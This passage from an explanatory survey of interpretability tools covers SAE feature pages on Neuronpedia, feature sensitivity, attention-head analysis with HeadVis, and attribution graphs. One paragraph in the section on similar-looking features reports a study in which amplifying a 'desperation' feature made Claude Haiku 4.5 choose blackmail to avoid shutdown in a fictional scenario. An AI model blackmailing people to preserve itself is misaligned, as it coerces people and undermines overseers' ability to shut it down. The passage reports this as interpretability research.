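The ConceptViz study assessed how usable the interface was and how well each part helped users explore features. In the SAEfarer pilot, the students explored a classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets. Several also wanted to find groups of related features, including features that activate together. A map could show such groups if it placed features by when they fire rather than by how a language model describes them.

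No published study seems to have tested whether people predict a network's behaviour better with an atlas, or any of these feature maps, than with something simpler, such as a searchable list.

Researchers have run controlled experiments on projections in general. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 techniques on eight datasets. People did best with t-SNE and UMAP when finding clusters or deciding which cluster a point belonged to. Linear techniques were better for judging which cluster was densest, and no technique was best at all four tasks. This supports using t-SNE or UMAP to find groups in a layer. However, the researchers chose datasets whose clusters were clearly visible in at least one projection, so the experiment could not show how often people see clusters in data that has none. The datasets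 were also small, with at most 1,083 points, compared with a million in an atlas.

People read more from these plots than the plots can support. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters in projections that do not preserve those distances. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2025) reviewed 136 papers, interviewed researchers, and found the same habit. These people work with data for a living, so a warning in an atlas caption is unlikely to be enough. A useful experiment would show people maps of real activations mixed with maps of artificial data that has no clusters, and ask them which groups are real.

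## Reading a feature's page in a language model

To check the short description that a feature map gives, researchers open a page of evidence about the feature. Text has no direct counterpart to the generated image. An optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a small change to the numbers that represent a word usually gives numbers that match no word.

The usual layout comes from the interface that Bricken and colleagues published with their one-layer transformer in 2023. Johnny Lin's site Neuronpedia now has pages of this kind for models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. It also has a search that covers 50 million features and other directions, and a viewer for circuit graphs.

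### What the page contains

Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, warns that a feature page can seem overwhelming at first. The page for feature 20156 in layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B is an easy place to start because the feature seems to respond to the word "dashboard".

**Text examples.** The page lists the passages that activate the feature most strongly and colours each token by its activation. The colours show which part of a passage activates the feature, which may be a single word in a passage about company finances. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text can't explain it.

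**Histogram.** As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, this chart shows a random sample of the feature's nonzero activations, with activation strength on the horizontal axis and the number of cases on the vertical axis. The strongest examples all come from its far right end. The activation density, a separate figure, is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. Neuronpedia lists it as 0.003% for the dashboard feature. The page draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so if the density was measured on the same text, all the evidence comes from roughly 94 tokens.

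**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** These lists estimate what the feature does to the model's next word. For each token t in the vocabulary, the program computes

logit weight = **d** · **u**ₜ

where **d** is the feature's direction and **u**ₜ holds the weights that the model uses to score token t. If **d** were (1, 0.5), a token with weights (2, 0.4) would get 2.2 and a token with (−0.4, 0.2) would get −0.3. The dashboard feature's highest real values are 2.17 for "Dashboard", 1.60 for "dashboards" and 1.23 for "DASH". At the other end are "Jews" at −0.35 and "wine" at −0.32, which have nothing obvious in common. Bricken and colleagues suspect that small weights of this kind are interference from other features in superposition, so a reader can usually ignore them. The calculation also skips every layer between the feature and the output, which makes it less reliable for a feature as early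 as layer 9.

Some researchers look at the weights for the whole vocabulary instead of the top ten. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* summarises the distribution of these weights by its spread, skew and tail heaviness to characterise a feature quickly.

**Description.** A language model writes the description from the other evidence. One of Neuronpedia's methods gives it 24 tokens around each peak activation, the token at the peak, and the ten most promoted tokens. GPT-4o mini described the example feature as "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite described it as "dashboard". The two descriptions lead to different predictions for a sentence about a car's dashboard. A reader can check which prediction is right by typing such a sentence into the page's test box, which runs the model being studied on new text and shows the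 activations.

**Steering.** This control, which the site also offers as a separate tool, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while the model writes:

**x**′ = **x** + α**d**

The user sets α, which amplifies the feature when positive and suppresses it when negative. A very large α can push the activations far outside their ordinary range, much as optimizing a generated image can.

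### How each element can change the guess

Bricken and colleagues used nearly all of these elements to investigate one feature from their small model. The feature seems to detect Arabic script rather than the Arabic language. Its strongest examples are in Arabic, so a reader would first guess "Arabic text", but it also fires on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same letters.

The histogram shows that the feature is less specific to Arabic script when it is weakly active. The researchers scored every token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally, and coloured the bars by that score. Tokens in Arabic script make up 98% of the cases where the activation is above 5, but only 25% of those where the feature is barely active. That is still far above the script's 0.13% share of the training tokens, but a reader who saw only weak activations might well guess that the feature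 responds to something else.

The feature also does not fire on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different feature fired on exactly those tokens. A list of activating examples cannot show this, however long it is. Bricken and colleagues offer a second view that starts from a passage and shows every feature active on each token.

Most of the vocabulary has weights near zero, but a small, separate group of promoted tokens lies far to the right and consists of Arabic characters and fragments of them. Some fragments appear as the codes \xd8 and \xd9, which look like noise unless the reader knows that many Arabic characters begin with one of them. These tokens suggest that the feature fires on Arabic script and makes more of it likely to follow.

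Two interventions support this interpretation. When the researchers set the feature to zero on a passage, the model got worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that fitted their interpretation. Because this model has only one layer, the promoted tokens closely approximate the feature's real effect. The researchers chose this feature partly because a program can recognise Arabic script, unlike, say, text about fantasy games.

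### Meanings that change with the dataset

A page usually takes its examples from a single collection of text, and a different collection can suggest a different meaning for the feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. In Quora questions, the neuron's strongest examples asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie.

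The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

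The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is perhaps more worrying, because it means ten coherent examples are hardly evidence that a direction has a special role in the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. Suppose the space has two coordinates and the neuron is the first, with song questions at (3, 5), other Quora questions at (1, 5), dated events at (3, −5) and other Wikipedia sentences at (1, −5). The neuron ranks songs first among the Quora questions and dated events first among the Wikipedia sentences, although it represents neither. Some of the patterns may also have been subjective, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and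 another found 1.6.

Combining all the text into one collection might not help. The ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in any two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top example from one collection would outrank every top example from the other, so a combined list would hide the second meaning. A page should therefore show separate lists for different kinds of text.

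Some directions do have a stable meaning. In 1.9% of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The study also examined only neurons and whole sentences, whereas sparse autoencoders are designed to find directions that are active only occasionally, so their features may be less prone to the illusion.

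A feature's strongest examples can mislead. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in DINOv2 that fired on pictures of Brazil, including the flag and Rio de Janeiro, but its strongest examples in ImageNet were lamps. Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with shuffled weights, and it still produced features that fired on a single word such as "file" or "nature". A list of examples that all share one word can therefore come from the text alone, which is a reason to check that the promoted tokens also make sense before concluding that the model has learned something.

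### Features that stay silent on matching text

A description can fit every example on the page and still fail to predict when the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the description was too broad. Neuronpedia described a feature of Gemma 2 9B as relating to coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML written to fit that description produced an activation of 0. A sentence about the programming language Dart produced 135.5, above the listed maximum of 80.6.

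The feature itself can also be patchy, firing on some watermelon passages, for example, and not on others just like them. A test that starts from the description can't tell these two faults apart. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the problem by leaving the description out. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its activating examples, and measure it in four steps:

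1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations.
2. Ask GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new passages that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the model on the new passages.
4. Divide the number that activate the feature by the number of new passages.

They applied this to a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had a description score of at least 0.9, meaning a language model could predict the feature's activations very well from its description. Most of these were also sensitive, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Eight features with scores above 0.9 did not fire on any new passage. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the new passages opened with the crucial words, leaving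 the model no earlier context.

A simplified case shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose a feature fires on 20 of every 1,000 passages about watermelons and on nothing else. Someone who knows only the description "watermelons" can separate activating passages from random text without a mistake, so the description gets a perfect score. But a new passage about watermelons has only a 2% chance of activating the feature.

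Human judges confirmed that the new passages were fair tests. They compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. The check covered 102 passages, and the judges included members of the research team.

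The proportion of insensitive features could be higher in general, because Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of their initial 10,000 features, dropping those that fired too rarely or needed a longer passage to activate. They found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

One known cause is absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader feature's cases. A "maths" feature may not fire on algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead, much as a second feature covered "al-" in Arabic. Anyone who uses the "maths" feature to monitor the model will miss these cases, even though the model has picked up the concept.

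Translation can expose the same weakness. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia descriptions concerned meaning rather than spelling or grammar. In a late layer, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. For instance, a feature described as "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

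The real gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than the measured one. Karne selected features that fired on the English originals, which favours English. Karne also checked just the final token of each sentence, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counted as a miss. Neither choice explains the difference between the two Serbian versions, which have the same words and meaning in different scripts.

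### Similar pages, different effects

Two features can have nearly identical pages even though only one influences the model's answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features whose examples and promoted tokens were related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

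The difference showed up in the later features that each one connects to. The ineffective feature connected to features for writing colours as codes, such as #6dbe5b, and the effective one to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers ranked these connections by the strength of the weights between two features, adjusted for how often the two are active together, so that strongly connected features that are never active together do not dominate the list. From these connections, they also predicted that the ineffective feature would matter when the question is about codes. To test this, they asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

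They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different parts of the page. The score is (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1), where rank is the right feature's position, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Evidence given to the model | Average score |
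|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard page was barely better than guessing for identifying the feature that mattered. Adding downstream features helped modestly. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked between second and third on average. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

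All ten groups tested suppression. The evidence on amplification comes from a single set of features, related to desperation, in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which an AI system could avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, which the model ordinarily refuses to do. Only one of these features had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model choose blackmail when amplified.

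### Strongest examples or the whole range

Designers have to decide which examples to show. Suppose a feature fires weakly, at strength 1, on 90 tokens and strongly, at strength 9, on 10 tokens. A top-ten list shows only the strong cases. A random sample of ten shows about nine weak ones, which have little effect on the model. Sampling ten in proportion to strength shows about five of each, because both groups have the same total strength (90 × 1 = 10 × 9).

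Bricken and colleagues sampled examples evenly across eleven levels of activation, so that the strongest examples would not hide a neuron's other meanings. One of the researchers scored 412 of these levels from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Strong activations fitted his interpretations better than weak ones.

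*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found a similar decline using a task with a right answer. People tried to spot the one example in a set that did not activate the feature, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. Across 56 features, they were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. A page that shows only top examples will therefore make a feature look more consistent than it is. The best compromise is probably a short list of the strongest examples, followed by a labelled sample from the rest of the activation range and a few similar passages that don't activate the feature.

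Language models' scores on the intruder task correlated closely with people's (0.85), which partly justifies using them to judge whether examples belong together but doesn't validate them for other tasks. The description scores, the comparison of *SAEExplainer* with Neuronpedia's descriptions in its main experiments, and the ranking of features by downstream connections all depend on language models. The people in these studies looked for patterns, spotted intruders or compared passages. None of the studies gave people a complete feature page and asked them to predict the feature's activation on new text, although researchers have run similar tests with photographs and generated images since 2020.

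## Working out what an attention head does

A feature's activation belongs to one token, so highlighted text can display it. An attention head usually involves two tokens, because it reads from an earlier one and writes to the current one. To describe a head, a researcher needs to know how it selects the tokens it reads from and what it copies from them. The usual display, a heatmap with a row and a column for every token, shows only where the head reads.

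### Where a head reads and what it copies

Selecting and copying use separate sets of weights, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Let **x**ᵢ be the list of numbers at the current token and **x**ⱼ the list at a token it might read from. Apart from a scaling constant, the head computes

sᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ · **W** **x**ⱼ

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ **C** **x**ⱼ

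where **W** combines the query and key weights (QK for short) and **C** combines the output and value weights (OV). Softmax, applied across all the tokens the head can read from, turns the raw scores s into the attention a. A heatmap shows a and leaves out **C**.

Small models make a characteristic mistake because of this split. Suppose a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", the head reads from "keep", and what it copies makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, so it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The heatmap would show that the head reads from "keep" at both prepositions, but not which words it makes more likely.

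A heatmap can also exaggerate how much information moves. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) shows that a token's contribution is its attention multiplied by the length of the vector the head copies from it. A token with attention 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4, while a token with attention 0.2 and a vector of length 10 contributes 2, five times as much. In BERT, the tokens that separate passages get a lot of attention but contribute little, because their vectors tend to be small where their attention is high.

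Newer models do something similar with the marker at the start of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to that marker in a typical prompt. One head in Gemma 7B reads from the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise from the marker, which has the smallest value vector. A bright column over the first token can therefore mean that the head is doing almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues' viewer corrects for this by multiplying each cell by the size of the value vector, but doesn't show what the vector means.

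### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Researchers first argued over whether attention explains a model's answers. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes a classifier that judged a film review strongly negative while attending to the word "waste". A different pattern of attention, centred on "was", produced the same judgement. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention in trained classifiers and found it only a noisy predictor of which words mattered.

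Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights one text at a time, without training a model that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such models, they got different weights with nearly the same predictions, but the new weights were usually less informative. They tested this by fixing the weights in a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, that model scored 0.91 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.86 with equal weights for every word and 0.70 with the alternative weights.

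Most of this debate concerned older classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes, so its results may not carry over to a transformer with hundreds of heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran a small test on language models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% and saw no reliable improvement in the models' predictions. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away and ran the LLaMA models with just two random seeds.

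There is less evidence from studies with people. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still found attention explanations unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that heatmaps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing the model's internals.

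### The HeadVis procedure

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, combines several displays of a head with ways to test what they suggest. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *HeadVis*. A typical investigation goes through these steps:

1. Choose a head from a scatter plot whose axes can show the layer or any of several computed metrics. Heads with extreme values are often easier to interpret.
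2. Browse real text. The display colours each token by the most attention it pays to any other token, and hovering over it shows which ones it reads from.
3. Check for clusters. The tool collects the token pairs with the largest outputs and applies PCA separately to their queries, keys and outputs.
4. Break the raw score for one pair of tokens into pairs of features, and do the same for what the head copies.
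5. Type in new text and see whether the attention changes as expected.

The fourth step uses QK attribution, a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025). A sparse autoencoder first splits each token's list into features. Multiplying out the raw score then gives one term for each pair of query and key features, plus terms for the constant and the reconstruction error. OV attribution similarly breaks down the copied information by pairing features at the token the head reads from with features the head writes at the current token.

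After a sentence about Aunt Mary Sue, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a query feature for "Mary" pairs with a key feature for "token after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. Suppose "Mary" has strength 2 and "token after Mary" has strength 3, while the aunt-or-uncle name feature has strength 1 on the query side and 2 on the key side. If both pairings have a weight of 1 and the mixed pairings have a weight of 0, the raw attention score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8.

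This breakdown doesn't fully explain how much attention a token gets, because softmax makes that depend on the other tokens' scores too. A token that scores 8 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token scores 5, but only half if the other token also scores 8. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every other token, but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

The researchers tested their interpretation on a simpler prompt about Aunt Sally by removing the aunt-name features from the keys at "Sally". The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to make the change in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads at once, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending. Understanding one head may therefore not be enough to predict what the model does without it.

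The published evidence for HeadVis consists mainly of case studies of four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the tool's designers chose and interpreted themselves. These cases can show that the tool sometimes leads experts to a testable idea, but not how often it does so, whether other people would interpret the same displays the same way, or whether a simpler viewer would have been enough.

### Repeating an earlier pattern

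An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", at the second "Aunt", it attends to "Sally", the token that followed the first "Aunt", and promotes it as the next word. HeadVis finds such heads with an induction score, a head's average attention to tokens in that position. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) use this score to pick an induction head out of the 192 heads in the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Hovering over a repeated species name shows that each token attends to the token that followed it in the earlier copy.

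Luger and colleagues also found a head that matches sounds. In a poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. QK attribution pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution shows the head copying the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The text view showed the unexpected link, and the feature pairs likely explain it. The induction score cannot measure this behaviour because it counts only exact matches.

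Even ordinary induction depends on a second head. Elhage and colleagues found that an earlier head first records, at each token, which token came before it, so "Sally" carries the information that it followed "Aunt". This earlier head is easy to overlook because a heatmap shows only that it reads from the previous token, not that it plays a role in induction. Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still found the matching positions. Luger and colleagues report no comparable test of the rhyming head.

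### Three behaviours in one head

Earlier research had identified a head that helps the model track line width by reading, at one line break, from a previous one. Browsing ordinary text in HeadVis revealed two more behaviours of the same head. The model splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and at "776" the head reads from "1". The head also links the pieces of long words, reading from "interpret" at "ability".

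The three behaviours could have been a single behaviour that people see as three. The PCA plots made that less likely, because the queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters. Like other projections, PCA can mislead, so Luger and colleagues use it only to generate hypotheses. A more direct test would be to build three simpler heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues have not done this, and they chose the head partly because its behaviours separated cleanly.

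Feature pairs from individual examples matched "1" with a three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers changed only the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. The displays didn't show this cutoff because they list strong examples, and the years that fail don't appear among them. The researchers don't explain the cutoff.

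### A head that resists a clear description

Kamath and colleagues studied the third head on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that it was one of several heads that read from the option carrying "correct answer" features. They tested this by suppressing those features at the right option and adding them at a wrong one, and the results supported their account. This established what the heads do on this question, but not elsewhere.

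None of the head's strongest examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions, and the PCA plots showed a single cloud. Feature pairs were more helpful. They showed that in a sentiment-classification function and in a dialogue, the head matched features for relevant content with features indicating that the model was about to repeat that content, and then copied it. The features differed between kinds of text, so Luger and colleagues checked whether the head treats them alike. The head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature to a direction similar to those of other features for relevant content, although their original directions had little in common. When they ran the same check on a year feature in the line-width head, they found only other year features.

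Luger and colleagues guess that this head has one general behaviour, but they aren't convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit almost any text where a model repeats something. Neither a person nor a language model can check a description against the rest of the data unless it is specific enough to be proved wrong.

### A pattern that appears only in controlled text

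A list of the tokens most involved in the fourth head contained mainly places, along with people and teams. The researchers found the real examples puzzling, so they wrote their own. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although of the two only Modrić played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head avoids items that belong together.

They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A head with no preference would do so about 20% of the time.

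The query and key weights show how this happens. Before the head applies them, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Afterwards, the similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is about 0.01. The head therefore seems to suppress the country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the most attention.

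The pattern was hard to see in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. A display based on the tokens alone could not have shown why, but feature pairs showed that "a" carried a Zambian feature. A ranking of other heads on that token led to an earlier head that had copied the feature from the name of a Zambian charity.

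Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the hypothesis predicts. But the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original 0.87. Also, the country was out of place here, rather than the city as in the test sentences. Luger and colleagues see both as cases of a broader behaviour, which is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to disprove. They say they have probably isolated only part of what the head does with places.

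### Limits of studying one head at a time

The four cases also don't show how much each head matters, since none of them reports switching a head off and measuring the change in the model's output. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments on older transformers in which removing heads with high attention hardly changed performance.

A head may also be the wrong unit to study. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have several unrelated behaviours without superposition, because it writes in many directions and later layers can separate the results. A neuron writes in only one direction, so the model needs other neurons to distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

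Better units might still be hard to display. The answer-selection head appears to match many kinds of query with many kinds of content, and a short list of feature pairs covers only a few of them. HeadVis also shows only one pair of tokens at a time, so it can't show how tokens compete for a head's attention, as when a head reads from A whenever A is present and otherwise from B. Luger and colleagues also want more work on heads that read over long distances.

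Neuronpedia offers HeadVis for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so many more people can now browse heads this way. Setting up the full procedure on a new model takes more work. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, can run entirely from precomputed files, but testing new text requires a running model, and breaking scores into feature pairs requires a sparse autoencoder or something similar. Someone with only the precomputed displays could have found the line-width head's three behaviours, but probably not the cutoff at 1986.

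## Tracing one answer through a circuit graph

A display of a single head or feature shows how it behaves across many texts. To explain one answer, a researcher needs to know which parts of the model were active on that prompt and how they affected each other. Researchers draw this as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges are the influences between them. Since 2025, software has been able to compute such a graph for almost any short prompt, but a person still decides which parts of the graph to keep and how to label them.

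### From hand-drawn circuits to computed graphs

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of the network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. In a convolutional network, one unit influences another in the next layer through weights that are the same for every photograph. A person could therefore look up a unit's largest incoming weights and sketch the circuit by hand.

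This is harder in language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, so a graph of neurons is difficult to label, and attention moves information between tokens by amounts that depend on the prompt. Later graphs therefore described one prompt at a time. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) drew the most important routes from the input tokens to the prediction. Users could adjust the threshold for importance and click on a line to see which attention head was mostly responsible for it. The smallest parts it displayed were still heads and neurons.

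Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used features instead in *Circuit Tracing* and called the result an attribution graph. They developed the method on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

### Building the graph

The first step replaces the model's MLPs with something easier to read. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but the neurons in between combine them in a nonlinear way that is hard to trace. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP itself, predicting its output from its input by way of a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Its activation is

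a = JumpReLU(**e** · **x**)

where **x** is the residual stream at the feature's layer and **e** is the direction that the feature reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The largest transcoder for the research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. The one for Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active.

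When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test left out the easiest cases.

For each prompt they study, the researchers correct the remaining errors by measuring the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, then adding it back as a constant. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way inside, because the correction guarantees it.

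Attention and normalization, which rescales each token's list of numbers, are still nonlinear. The program freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they had on the prompt. If a head at the last token gives "Dallas" an attention of 0.7, it will now always copy 0.7 of what it reads there. Only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next, so each edge has an exact value:

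edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source, and wₛₜ is the sum over all direct paths from s's output directions to t's input direction. These paths run through the residual stream and the attention heads, but not through other features. The edges into a feature add up to the feature's value before JumpReLU is applied.

### Influence and pruning in a small graph

The following graph, with invented numbers, has two input tokens, three features, one error node and one output.

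| Node | Edges into it | Share of its input |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 8 from "Dallas", 2 from the error node | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Say a capital | 6 from "capital" | 1 |
| Don't say Austin | 1 from "Dallas", 1 from the error node | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Output "Austin" | 5 from Texas, 3 from "say a capital", −2 from "don't say Austin" | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

The Texas feature has an activation of 8 + 2 = 10 and a weight of 0.5 to the output, which gives an edge of 5. The "don't say Austin" feature resembles one that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. That feature is active when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes that word less likely.

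To decide which nodes matter, the program ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the total input to its target, which gives the shares in the last column. If A is the table of all these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the one-step paths, A² the two-step paths and so on, and the strength of a path is the product of its shares. "Dallas" reaches the output through Texas (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) and through "don't say Austin" (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), so its influence is 0.5. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the program weights the influence on each by its probability.

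| Node | Influence on the output | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.5 | 25% |
| "Dallas" | 0.5 | 50% |
| Say a capital | 0.3 | 65% |
| "capital" | 0.3 | 80% |
| Error node | 0.2 | 90% |
| Don't say Austin | 0.2 | 100% |

The pruning rule keeps nodes from the top of this list until their cumulative share reaches a threshold, 80% by default. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share by the influence of the node it points to, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

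In this example, pruning leaves two neat paths, one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and one from "capital" through "say a capital". It removes the error node and the only feature that made "Austin" less likely. The remaining edges into the output add up to 8, although the true total is 6.

A replacement score measures how much of a graph people could interpret. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of path influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through non-error nodes. This graph's score is 0.8 before pruning and 0.7 after, because Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors.

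### From millions of edges to a few boxes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The default pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, depending on prompt length. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues show how the pruning threshold changes the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness here is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph, not from errors or pruned nodes.

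| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

There is no obvious place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

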